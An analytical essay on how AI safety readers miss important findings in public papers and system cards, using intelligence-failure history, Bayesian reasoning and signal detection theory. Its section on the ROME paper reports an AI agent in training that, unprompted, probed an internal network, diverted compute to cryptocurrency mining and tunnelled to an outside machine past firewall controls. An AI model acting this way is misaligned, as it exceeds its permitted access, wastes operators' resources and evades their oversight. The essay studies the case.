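# Why safety communities miss the implications of information already in public view

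## What it means to miss public information

AI laboratories publish research papers, technical reports and long safety documents about the systems they build, and anyone can read them online. Several communities that study the dangers of advanced AI do read them, but they sometimes recognise the strategic meaning of a published result only months later, or never.

Governments have a related and much older problem with secret information. An intelligence service may hold reports that point to an attack and still be surprised by it. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl observes that warnings were available before most surprise attacks. Scholars have studied these failures since the 1960s, and much of the vocabulary for describing an overlooked document comes from their work.

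### The readers and the documents

"AI safety" is a loose label for work on how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of the people who do this work are employed by the companies that build the models. Others work for independent research groups such as Redwood Research and METR, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew its sample of safety papers from a list of organisations that includes all of these. The policy audience is wider, and includes RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which all reviewed the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft.

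Much of the discussion takes place on internet forums, where unaffiliated writers can post next to professional researchers. Ahmed and colleagues studied these forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in a 2024 ethnography, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises. They found close-knit networks, a shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk of "epistemic monoculture", in which everyone comes to think alike. Such a network can probably spread a finding fast once a trusted member has seen it, but it may also leave a whole class of documents unread because no trusted member reads them.

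The most distinctive of these documents is the system card, a developer's public report on an AI model's abilities, tests and risks. It grew out of the model card, a short statement of a model's details, intended uses and evaluation data. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some are long, such as Anthropic's 124-page card for Claude 4, and some rely on other documents. Google DeepMind's brief model card for Gemini 3 Pro states that the model reached none of the company's "Critical Capability Levels", but readers have to open a separate report to find out what those levels are. The levels are part of a safety framework, a company's own policy on which dangerous abilities call for which precautions. Samadi's main complaint is that outsiders often get a polished conclusion without the decision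 rule or test conditions behind it.

Public records from outside the laboratories also matter. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. Several of their proposals rely on open-source intelligence, which means analysing publicly available information to answer a specific question. Bollinger and colleagues write that specialists in this field already know how to read procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings, but do not treat them as relevant to AI safety. These specialists and people working on AI safety seldom work together.

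### A strict definition

A miss is a failure to draw an important conclusion that the available information supported at the time. The term applies only if the document was public and the conclusion followed from it, given what competent readers in the field already knew. Someone must also have faced a decision that the conclusion ought to have affected, and the readers in question must have reached the conclusion too late to affect it, or not at all.

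This definition excludes secrets. Bollinger and colleagues count model telemetry and internal logs among the most telling signs that an AI system is out of control, but companies keep both private, so a reader without access to them has not missed public information. Nor has a reader who believed a company's lie about a test result when no other public source contradicted it, because that reader drew the conclusion the available evidence supported.

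Unpredictable events are a harder case because from the outside they look like misses. Gomez (2025), in *What We Mean When We Call Something an Intelligence Failure*, gives the fall of the Berlin Wall as an example. On 9 November 1989 an inexperienced East German official made ambiguous remarks about border crossings at an impromptu press conference. Crowds went to the checkpoints, and within hours the guards let them through. The official had no idea what the remarks would set off, so it is hard to see what an analyst could have read that morning to predict it. Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the Unknown Unknown*, separates surprises that nobody had considered possible from those in which analysts misread signals they had. Bar counts the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973 as a misreading because Israeli intelligence had ample indications of it.

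Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote a postmortem for the CIA on its failure to foresee the Iranian revolution, distinguishes two meanings of failure in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). In one, the estimate did not match what happened. In the other, analysts fell short of what good work with the available information would have produced. Only the second resembles a miss, but people often infer it from the first, assuming that a wrong answer must have come from bad thinking. Jervis concludes that better analysis of Iraq's supposed weapons programmes before the 2003 war would have made the estimates less certain without reversing them. So a safety community missed the danger of a published technique only if people could have inferred that danger when the paper appeared. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known, makes it easy to overstate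 how foreseeable the danger was.

The condition about decisions is also hard to meet. Jervis doubts that Washington would have found an effective policy even if it had recognized the Shah's weakness earlier, because outsiders could do little about the forces inside Iran.

### From publication to action

Several things have to happen before a public document leads anyone to act. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a chain for military warning that the strategist Thomas Mahnken devised. An enemy acts, and intelligence collects the evidence or fails to. Analysts then interpret it, decision-makers choose whether to respond, and the response is right or wrong. With public documents, the collection step only requires someone to notice them. It also helps to treat combining facts and passing them from one person to another as separate steps.

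Take one real sentence. OpenAI cautioned in the system card for its o1 model that its risk tests gave only a lower bound, because more prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more ability. Suppose the conclusion worth drawing is that a safety rule tied to the published scores would take effect too late. The path from the sentence to a better rule has five steps:

1. Noticing. A reader gets as far as the caveat and registers it.
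2. Interpreting. The reader works out that the score is a floor, although a summary label such as "medium risk" invites people to take it for a ceiling.
3. Combining. The reader sets the caveat beside a fact from elsewhere, for instance that outside users have drawn much more out of earlier models after release.
4. Passing on. The reader tells a person who writes or applies such rules, in terms that person can use.
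5. Acting. That person changes the rule, or has a good reason to leave it alone.

Any of these steps can fail while the others work. Someone may understand the caveat but never have come across the second fact. A failure in any of the first three steps is a miss by the reader. If the fourth fails, the reader has drawn the conclusion but the decision-maker has missed it. If only the last step fails, the fault lies in the response, and nobody has missed anything. Gomez mentions a 1990 American estimate that correctly predicted Yugoslavia would break up in ethnic violence but had no apparent effect on policy. In Gomez's view, officials are free to disregard an assessment, and it makes little sense to blame the analysts when they do.

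If, for illustration, each of the five steps succeeded four times in five, independently of the rest, a document would get through all of them about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A community could therefore be fairly good at every step and still usually fail. Real communities have many readers, and only one of them has to notice. Extra readers help less at later steps, where they can make it unclear whose job it is to act. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about governments in a foreword reproduced in part in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), writing that surprise includes "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost".

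### Signals, noise and expectations

A signal is information that bears on the question a reader needs answered. Noise is information that is irrelevant to that question or misleading about it, and it can distract the reader from signals. The terms come from communications engineering. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) credits a small circle around Albert and Roberta Wohlstetter, strategists at the RAND research institute, with bringing them into intelligence analysis. Roberta Wohlstetter is best known for applying them to Pearl Harbor (RAND, *Roberta Wohlstetter*, 2019). Whether a passage is signal or noise depends on the question. A table of a model's coding scores is a signal to someone comparing products, but it may be noise to someone looking for signs that the model is deceptive.

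Readers also interpret new information through a mindset, or set of expectations. The standard treatment is the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which collects articles Richards Heuer wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Jervis quotes an example from Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates in 1962. Kent said the analysts missed the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba because they could not believe that Khrushchev would make such a mistake.

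Analysts hope to provide strategic warning, which is notice of a major change early enough to change plans. Copple contrasts it with tactical warning, which comes in the last days before a war. American and British services told their governments of a Russian attack on Ukraine three months ahead, while the field hospitals near the border, a tactical sign, appeared only days before it. A warning can also be a false alarm, about something that does not exist or does not happen, and people stop listening to a service that issues too many false alarms.

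### How much a piece of evidence should count

The definition of a miss requires that a conclusion "followed" from the evidence. Probability theory can make that more exact. It begins with the base rate, which is how common something is before any particular evidence is considered. The weight of a new item is its likelihood ratio: how much more probable the item is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule joins the two:

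posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's trials of the method, wrote Bayes' theorem as R = PL, where the revised odds (R) are the prior odds (P) multiplied by the likelihood ratio (L). Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* uses the example of a report that foreign troops have moved to a border. If the analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. To complete the example, suppose that one comparable crisis in ten has ended in war. The prior odds are then 1 to 9, and the report raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 per cent. A second report, three times as likely under war as under peace, would on its own raise the probability from 10 to 25 per cent. Together the two reports give odds of 6 to 9, or 40 per cent. If two analysts held one report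 each, neither would reach that figure.

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the weight of the second item does not depend on the first. Two news stories about the same system card count as one piece of evidence. In a subtler case that Zlotnick describes, threats, propaganda and military alerts come before an invasion. By the time troops move, an analyst who doubts that war is coming will have decided that the big power is applying pressure and will stop short of force. Troop movements fit that view almost as well as they fit an invasion, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1, and a report of them barely shifts the odds at the time, even though it later looks decisive.

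Under this rule, readers can also miss a conclusion that is uncertain or even improbable. If a precaution takes little money or effort and the harm it guards against is grave, an 18 per cent chance may be reason enough to act, and a reader who leaves the estimate at 10 per cent has missed something important. It follows that some misses can go undiscovered because the harm happened not to occur.

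### Intelligence studies, and where the comparison weakens

Marrin, in *Intelligence Studies, Intelligence Analysis, and Multidisciplinary Learning*, defines intelligence studies as the study of intelligence as a function of government. According to *Comparing national approaches to the study of intelligence*, by Van Puyvelde, Wirtz and colleagues, its usual starting point is a 1949 book by Sherman Kent, and it grew into an academic field in the 1980s, when universities began to offer courses and scholars founded two journals. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2025) reports roughly 100 programmes at American universities.

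Surprise attack became the field's central problem partly because, as Jervis says, failures to anticipate it are so traumatic. Israel had a further reason: its defence plans depended on enough warning to call up the reserves. Failures also leave more records for scholars to study. After the 1973 war, an Israeli commission heard 58 witnesses in secret, and historians can now read the testimony. Van Puyvelde and colleagues describe similarly large amounts of material becoming available after American failures. Scholars therefore know far more about how warning fails than about how it succeeds. Jervis concedes that studying failures alone cannot show whether a supposed cause was also present when warning succeeded.

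Intelligence failures differ most from overlooked documents in the role of concealment. Jervis calls intelligence a game between hiders and finders, in which the hiders usually have the easier job. Before the 1973 attack, Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal until Israeli analysts took the troop movements for routine, and in the final week it announced that it was releasing 20,000 reservists. Most researchers, by contrast, want people to read and understand their technical papers. Companies fall in between, since they have products to sell and choose which tests to report, but selective emphasis is much milder than planned deception. Published research should therefore be easier to interpret correctly than an enemy's preparations, and explanations of surprise that rely on deception apply poorly to it.

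Technical evidence also stays useful longer. Zlotnick points out that evidence about a government's policy loses value over time because governments reconsider. A measured result about a particular model does not change in that way, although a company's safety framework can.

Other differences make the reader's task harder. An intelligence agency assigns analysts to a country and expects reports from them, whereas forum writers and most researchers read what interests them. An attack also settles the argument about whether it was coming. A paper on a training method is seldom followed by such a decisive event, so people can disagree for years about whether its readers were slow or merely cautious.

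## Relevant passages lost among irrelevant ones

### Pearl Harbor

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Congress published 39 volumes of evidence about the attack. Roberta Wohlstetter used them to reconstruct what officials had known beforehand. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she concluded that the Americans had collected plenty of good intelligence but failed to pick out the parts that mattered.

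*The Intractability of Strategic Surprise* (1996), a study from the US National Defense University, lists what they had. American codebreakers could read Japan's main diplomatic code, under a programme named MAGIC, and some of the codes of Japanese agents in American ports. The Navy followed Japanese naval radio traffic even where it could not read the messages. The embassy in Tokyo sent good political analysis, the British passed on some of their own secrets, and American newspapers printed accurate reports from Japan. Piacine (1997), in *Pearl Harbor*, sets out the most important intercepts by date, among them these:

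| Date (1941) | Intercepted message |
|---|---|
| 24 September | Tokyo divides Pearl Harbor into five areas and asks its Honolulu consulate to report the warships in each |
| 5 November | Tokyo gives its Washington embassy until 25 November to sign an agreement |
| 22 November | Tokyo extends the deadline to 29 November, after which "things are automatically going to happen" |
| 30 November to 2 December | Tokyo orders embassies and consulates to destroy code machines and codes |
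| 7 December | Tokyo tells its ambassador to deliver a final reply by 1 p.m., which was 7.30 a.m. in Honolulu |

Listed in this order, the messages look like a countdown, but officials in 1941 received them one at a time, mixed with many others, and could often find an ordinary explanation. Japanese agents regularly sent Tokyo similar information about the Panama Canal, the Philippines and the American west coast, so the September message did not stand out. Naval intelligence officers also knew that Tokyo liked short reports, and they assumed the five areas were a way of shortening them. One army colonel thought the message showed unusual interest in the harbour, but few others gave it much attention. Japan would have been almost as likely to request ship positions without a plan to attack Hawaii as with one, so the request's likelihood ratio was close to 1. Only the grid of areas gave a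 reader some reason to put it higher.

Many of the competing reports were true. The Navy's "war warning" of 27 November, which George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings* reproduces, named the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. The Naval History and Heritage Command, the US Navy's historical office, judges that the evidence in Washington pointed overwhelmingly to the Philippines. Japanese aircraft did attack the Philippines, about nine or ten hours after Pearl Harbor. A report about South-East Asia was therefore relevant to a commander in Manila but irrelevant to one in Honolulu.

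Other reports pointed to Hawaii but came from doubtful sources. In January 1941 Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, passed on a story from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor if relations broke down. Washington had no independent intelligence agency to investigate it, according to the historian Sean Scanlon in the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. In *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, Johnson judges most of the further warnings that a later author credited to Korean, Dutch and British informants to be poor. Grew's report turned out to be right, but an official who had received many such rumours could not easily have distinguished it from the false ones.

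In the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, L. B. Kirkpatrick describes two more of the obstacles Wohlstetter identified. American forces had gone on alert on 17 June, 25 July and 16 October without an attack following, so a fourth warning carried less force. Secrecy was the other obstacle, because only a few people saw the MAGIC messages, they saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others had understood them in the same way.

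Wohlstetter blamed interpretation because, in the words Kirkpatrick quotes, the failure was "not for want of the relevant materials". But Wohlstetter conceded that nobody ever held all the signals at once. Officials also lacked the date of the attack and a reliable list of targets, and they misjudged how much risk Japan would accept. The materials could therefore support the conclusion that war was days away and that Hawaii deserved more protection, but not a prediction that bombers would come on Sunday morning.

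The attack on the Philippines is better evidence that collecting more information would not have been enough. American commanders in Manila learned of the attack on Pearl Harbor nine or ten hours before Japanese bombers arrived, but were still unprepared. American intelligence wrongly believed that Japan's Zero fighter could not reach Philippine airfields from Formosa (now Taiwan), and it knew that Japan's large carriers were busy at Hawaii. The commanders therefore did not take the news as a warning that they might be attacked too.

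Piacine, a career intelligence officer, rejects the label "intelligence failure". Piacine argues that analysts gave leaders enough information to expect war on or about 7 December, and blames poor leadership and a confused chain of command. The historian David Kahn, by contrast, argued that the material Washington could read contained nothing about a raid on Hawaii. Japanese naval messages might have mentioned one, but according to *Appendix A. Naval Messages Intercepted between 5 September and 4 December 1941*, the US Navy did not decode the ones reproduced there until 1945 and 1946.

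### Hits, misses and false alarms

Wohlstetter used the words "signal" and "noise" without attaching numbers to them. Signal detection theory does attach numbers. Engineers developed it for radar in the early 1950s, and psychologists soon applied it to human perception. It describes anyone who must look at a stream of items and decide, for each one, whether it is worth attention. There are four possible outcomes:

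| | Reader flags the paper | Reader passes over it |
|---|---|---|
| **The paper matters** | Hit | Miss |
| **The paper does not matter** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

A miss in this table is a failure at the first of the five steps, noticing.

The theory assumes that every paper makes an impression of some strength on the reader. Papers that matter make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some trivial papers look alarming and some important ones look dull. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, measured in units of the spread within each group. If both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, two observed rates are enough to calculate it:

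d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here d′ is the sensitivity, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold is how strong an impression a paper must make before the reader flags it. A reader can lower the threshold at will, but will then flag more trivial papers as well as more important ones. Raising sensitivity takes more skill or better material to judge from, such as the full text instead of the abstract.

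Suppose that 10,000 papers appear and 10 of them matter. A reader who flags 90 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest discriminates well, with a d′ of about 2.9. But this reader flags about 500 irrelevant papers along with 9 relevant ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged papers matter.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The prior odds that a paper matters are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. This reader is 18 times as likely to flag a paper that matters as one that doesn't (0.90 ÷ 0.05). Multiplying gives odds of 18 to 999, so a flagged paper has about a 1 in 56 chance of mattering. Even with a 5 per cent error rate, most flags are false, because that rate applies to nearly a thousand times as many papers as the hit rate does.

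A colleague who receives the flagged papers may open the first thirty, find nothing relevant and give up. There is about a 58 per cent chance that all thirty were flagged wrongly. The colleague would then have ignored a reader who had found nine of the ten relevant papers.

A second screening by another reader with the same error rates would cut the 508 flagged papers to about 33, of which 8 matter. It would also miss, on average, one more of the ten papers that matter. These figures assume that the two readers make their mistakes independently, whether both are people or one is an AI system. Two people who learned what to look for on the same forum will tend to overlook the same papers.

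### Where to set the threshold

How readily a reader should flag depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Call the cost of a false alarm C_F and the cost of a miss C_M, and let q be the probability that a paper matters once the reader has seen the evidence. Flagging it costs C_F if it turns out not to matter, an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_F. Passing over it has an expected cost of q × C_M. Flagging is the better choice when

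q × C_M > (1 − q) × C_F

which rearranges to

q / (1 − q) > C_F / C_M

By Bayes' rule the left side equals p / (1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, where p is the base rate. Dividing both sides by p / (1 − p) gives the rule:

flag when the likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_F / C_M)

If 10 papers in 10,000 are relevant, irrelevant papers outnumber relevant ones 999 to 1. If missing a relevant paper and flagging an irrelevant one are equally bad, a paper should be flagged only if its features are at least 999 times as common among relevant papers as among irrelevant ones. Hardly any title or abstract provides such strong evidence, so the reader should flag almost nothing. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the required ratio falls to about 1, and the reader should flag every paper that looks even slightly more promising than average.

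The next table applies the rule to the reader in the example, keeping sensitivity fixed and changing only the costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Hits out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 26 | 6.4 | 50 |
| 590 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 500 |
| 6,200 | 0.16 | 9.8 | 2,000 |

The middle row describes the original reader, who behaves as though one miss were as bad as 590 false alarms. If a false alarm wastes half an hour, this reader treats a miss as equal to about 295 wasted hours. Whether that is too high or too low depends on the paper. Missing a benchmark result may do no harm, but missing a report of a new danger could be far worse than 295 wasted hours for a company about to run the same kind of training. In the last row the needed ratio is below 1, so the reader should open even some papers that look less promising than average.

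The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but in practice the harm grows as they accumulate. The first few only take some reading time. After several hundred, colleagues stop opening the reader's messages, just as the three alerts of 1941 dulled the response to the fourth. The reader's time is also limited. The 500 false alarms in the middle row would take 250 hours, or about six working weeks, so someone with two weeks to spare must either use a higher threshold or get help.

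*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* uses the same reasoning in a model of an analyst who must decide whether to alert a superior now or wait for more evidence. The model also accounts for the time needed to prepare a response. Applied to December 1941, it gives fairly low probabilities for each possible attack, but the harm from an attack was so great that the calculation might have given leaders useful warning.

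The model also treats the Japanese fleet's radio silence as considerable evidence, which American analysts misinterpreted. But Piacine cites testimony from Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, that radio analysts had been unsure where the Japanese carriers were on 134 days of the previous six months, or about 73 per cent of the time. Even if silence was certain before an attack, it would be only about 1.4 times as likely before an attack as on any other day (1 ÷ 0.73), so on this figure alone the missing carriers were weak evidence. Kimmel was defending a ruined career, however, and had a motive to make the silence look ordinary. His figure also doesn't distinguish brief uncertainty about a few ships from a long silence by a whole task force, which may have been much rarer.

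### The ROME paper

On 31 December 2025 a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba posted a paper about training AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools and running code. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu et al., 2025) presents the team's training software, an agent named ROME and ROME's scores on programming tests. The paper has 90 authors and 36 pages. Neither the title nor the abstract mentions that anything went wrong.

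The account of what went wrong begins around page 15, in a subsection called "Safety-Aligned Data Composition". Early one morning, the team reports, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations to earn digital money. The team first suspected a wrongly configured server or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records, they found that the traffic matched episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started these actions itself. In one case, it had connected to an outside machine in a way that could bypass the controls on incoming traffic. The team reports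 that no prompt had asked for any of this and that the tasks did not require it.

Alibaba's engineers were briefly in the same position as Wohlstetter's officials. They had the alerts from the start but at first gave them an ordinary explanation, as The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) also reports. But the odd traffic recurred and they could check it against a second set of records, an advantage that officials in Washington lacked in 1941.

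The preprint server lists two versions of the paper, dated 31 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, and no later revision. The passage that readers discussed in March was therefore public by 4 January at the latest. The paper gained wide notice on 7 March, when Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described it as new, although it was nine weeks old. The OECD, which keeps a public monitor of AI incidents, gave the same date to its own entry, *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The entry shows how easily irrelevant material gets in. Its explanation for classing the event as an incident or hazard begins with a wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot, a separate matter that Axios had mentioned further down in its story.

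A discussion on the forum LessWrong, titled *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue for instrumental reasons*, contained both the strongest reading of the passage and most of the objections to it. "Instrumental" refers to an old prediction in AI safety that a capable system might seek money, computing power or access whatever its final goal, because these help with almost any goal. According to the post, the agent had concluded that money would help it complete its task. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) made the same connection on 9 March.

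Commenters pointed out that Wang and colleagues do not describe any such reasoning by the agent. They call the actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use during training, which may mean only that the actions happened along the way. One commenter doubted that ROME was responsible at all. The passage is in the part of the paper about preparing data, where larger models such as Claude and Qwen produced examples for ROME to learn from, so one of those models may have been acting. Others suggested that an outside attacker or an employee mining for profit might be responsible, or that the story might be invented. Someone reported that detection software had classed the passage as AI-written, which led to an argument about whether such software works. Even if the software was right, the events could still have happened, because authors often use AI to write up real events.

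The team then gave its own explanation in a social media post on 8 March, which a LessWrong commenter quotes. According to the post, the model's task was a security audit, and it was investigating unusually heavy processor use on a server when it "went off-script" and decided to simulate a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process to examine. If so, the mining is much less mysterious, because an agent looking for the cause of heavy processor use has a reason to consider miners, and the mining need not have been an attempt to make money.

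The later statement does not fully account for what the paper reports. Wang and colleagues described real computing power going to mining, at real expense, whereas the statement refers to a simulation. The statement covers the miner but does not explain the connection to an outside machine. The paper also refers to repeated violations over several runs, but the statement seems to describe one task. Both versions of the paper are two months older than the explanation, so someone who reads only the paper will not learn of it. Analysts can compare rival explanations like these against the evidence in a table, but the decisive evidence here would be the logs, which the team has not published with the paper.

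In January, safety researchers could have concluded from the passage that an agent had taken unrequested actions during training, outside the boundary its developers had set, and that the developers learned of it from a firewall rather than from their own monitoring of the training. That conclusion still holds given the team's explanation. The passage never supported the larger claim that an AI had gone rogue to enrich itself, so readers who didn't draw that conclusion made no mistake. Any company training similar agents could have responded in January by checking what its servers were allowed to connect to. A company that would have made the check, but learned of the case only in March, lost about nine weeks.

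One LessWrong commenter asked why the story had taken so long to spread. Another answered that it was an anecdote in the safety section of a paper about something else, from one of the less famous AI companies, and that most such sections are boilerplate. People decide which papers to open by looking at titles, abstracts and company names, and here none of these was more typical of an important safety paper than of any other paper. In signal detection terms, the likelihood ratio at that stage was about 1 or lower. Even a very lenient reader, who considers a miss as bad as 590 false alarms, needs a ratio of at least 1.7 and so would have passed over the paper. The ratio was enormous on page 15, but only for people who read that far.

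### How much there is to read

The preprint server numbers papers in order within each month, and by that numbering *Let It Flow*, the ROME paper, was roughly the 24,900th it received in December 2025. That total includes physics, mathematics and other subjects, so far fewer papers bear on AI risk, but they are hard to count. A tally of papers labelled as safety research would have missed this one, which is listed under artificial intelligence and language processing and has an abstract about training methods. A reader who doesn't rely on labels would have at least as many papers to check as the 10,000 in the example, and as many again the next month. Reading 24,900 abstracts at one minute each would take 415 hours, and the abstract of *Let It Flow* would still not have revealed the relevant passages.

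System cards are fewer but far longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was 60 pages long. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, was more than 200, up from 124 for its Claude 4 card. Reading the Opus 4.6 card at two minutes a page takes most of a working day. The leading companies now release several models a year, and few people outside those companies read the cards for a living.

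Longer cards yield less per hour of reading if the number of important passages doesn't grow in step with the number of pages. Much of a card repeats the same tests for each new model, so a reader who has seen the last four versions of a table has little reason to study the fifth. Skipping it saves time, but the reader then misses any change in the table. Shorter cards would not necessarily help, given how much Samadi found missing from the existing ones.

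### Does more information improve judgment?

A reader who has found the relevant documents may still wonder how much of them to read before forming a view. In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Behavioral Problems of Adhering to a Decision Policy*, Slovic (1973) gave eight experienced horse-racing handicappers, people who predict race results for betting, a list of 88 facts about a horse's past performance. Each chose the 5 facts he considered most useful, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then predicted the results of 40 past races, with names and dates removed. They predicted each race four times, using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts, and stated their confidence each time.

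The handicappers picked the winner about 17 per cent of the time whether they had 5 facts or 40. Their average confidence started near 19 per cent, which was about right, and rose above 30 per cent. All eight became more confident with more facts, but Richards Heuer, who retold the experiment for CIA analysts, adds that two became more accurate, three became less accurate and three stayed the same.

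Eight people are a small sample, but other studies have had similar results. *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Oskamp, 1965) tested 32 judges, some of them clinical psychologists. They read a patient's life story in four instalments and answered the same 25 questions after each. Every question had five possible answers, so guessing would score about 20 per cent. Between the first instalment and the last, accuracy rose from 26 to 28 per cent, while confidence rose from 33 to 53 per cent.

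Later researchers returned to sport, where the right answer is known. In *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) asked American college football fans to predict games from successive batches of statistics. Confidence again rose more than accuracy. In *The Illusion of Knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) gave all participants the same statistics on basketball games and told half of them which teams were playing. This extra information made that half more confident but less accurate, because they relied on their opinions of the teams and gave the statistics less weight.

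These experiments have a limit that matters for reading AI documents. Slovic's handicappers had put the most useful facts first, so the next 35 were bound to add less, and many overlapped with what the handicappers already had. According to Heuer, more detail about factors an analyst has already considered should not be expected to improve the judgment much, but evidence that the analyst has the wrong value for one of those factors, or has misunderstood which factors matter, can improve it. The firewall story in *Let It Flow* was this more valuable kind of information for anyone who assumed that agents in training stay inside their sandbox.

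The handicappers also had every fact laid out before them, whereas someone reading a system card has to find the important passage first, and reading more pages makes that more likely. But the warning about confidence from the experiments still applies. A person who has read 150 pages of a 200-page card will probably feel surer that they understand the model than one who stopped at page 50, even if the passage that would change the assessment is on page 180.

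## New evidence fitted to old beliefs

Someone who finds the important page of a paper still has to interpret it, and does so using long-held beliefs. Alibaba's engineers did the same when they first attributed the firewall alerts to a misconfigured server. Heuer tried to explain this habit to CIA analysts.

### Heuer on mindsets

In the chapter *Perception*, Heuer argues that people see largely what they expect to see. They form a mindset quickly, from little information, but only solid evidence will change it. Until then, they fit whatever they learn into the picture they already have, so gradual change is easy to overlook. Heuer thought this was why an analyst new to a country sometimes notices things that experienced colleagues have missed for ten years.

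Heuer illustrates this with a series of drawings in which a man gradually turns into a woman. People who see a certain middle drawing on its own are as likely to see a man as a woman. Those who have followed the series from the man's end tend to keep seeing a man well after a fresh viewer would see a woman, and the reverse happens to those who start from the woman's end.

In another experiment, reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) briefly showed people a series of playing cards, some with red spades or black hearts. People were slower to identify the trick cards and made more mistakes with them. According to Heuer, they improved once they knew that such cards existed, but never did as well as with ordinary cards. So telling readers to keep an open mind probably helps less than one would hope.

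Heuer considered mindsets a necessity rather than a fault, because nobody could get through a day's reports without some idea of what matters. Heuer also didn't blame wishful thinking, because expectation explained the usual examples of it equally well. If that is right, people who fear rapid AI progress can overlook signs of it as easily as people who welcome it, when neither group expects it.

Working conditions add to the problem. Officials want an explanation within two or three days of an event, before most of the information has arrived, so analysts have to rely on their preconceptions. Once the explanation is in writing, both the analyst and the agency have a stake in it. A writer who publishes a verdict on an AI model within a week of its release is in much the same position.

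### Blurred pictures

Heuer also claimed that poor early information does lasting damage. The claim rests on an experiment that Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter published in 1964. They projected eight colour slides of ordinary subjects, such as a dog on grass, a fire hydrant and a motorway junction seen from the air, and slowly brought each one towards focus. Viewers started at one of three levels of blur, and the focusing took 13, 35 or 122 seconds. The projector always stopped at the same point, with the picture still too blurred for most people to recognise, and the viewers then reported what they saw.

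Viewers who had started with the blurriest version were the least likely to identify the final image. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the effect size from the original data as an eta squared of 0.78. This means the starting blur accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the results, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Bruner and Potter also showed some people pictures sharpening from extreme to moderate blur, and showed others the same pictures going from moderate to extreme. The first group did far worse. Bruner and Potter proposed that viewers make an early guess and keep it until the picture plainly contradicts it.

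Later researchers have found the effect again. In *Object identification in preschool children and adults*, Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff (2005) tested 48 children aged three to five and 16 adults on drawings that became clearer in small steps. All the age groups needed a clearer picture to recognise the object if they had started from a worse one, whether the experimenters had blurred the drawing, shrunk it, cropped it or covered it in visual noise. But the design may have exaggerated the difference. To keep total viewing time equal, the experimenters showed each image for 1.2 seconds to people who started from a clearer picture and for 0.6 seconds to those who started from a worse one.

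Rohrlich and colleagues showed 40 students 30 drawings, each in up to five versions. Starting with a blurrier version lowered recognition by about one standard deviation. In a follow-up, the effect lasted through gaps of up to 105 seconds filled with other pictures. It was much weaker when they built the images from coarse black squares. In earlier work with fragmented images, a blank screen lasting less than half a second removed the effect. With partly covered drawings, the effect sometimes does not appear.

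The finding about blur is therefore solid, but Bruner and Potter's explanation of it has held up less well. Students in the 2020 study identified the next version 44 per cent of the time after writing down a wrong guess and 43 per cent of the time after writing nothing. If clinging to a guess held people back, the first figure should have been clearly lower, although someone who writes nothing may still have a guess in mind. Rohrlich and colleagues think people first see the shapes grouped wrongly, for instance with a puppy's shadow as part of its body, and that this error carries over into later views.

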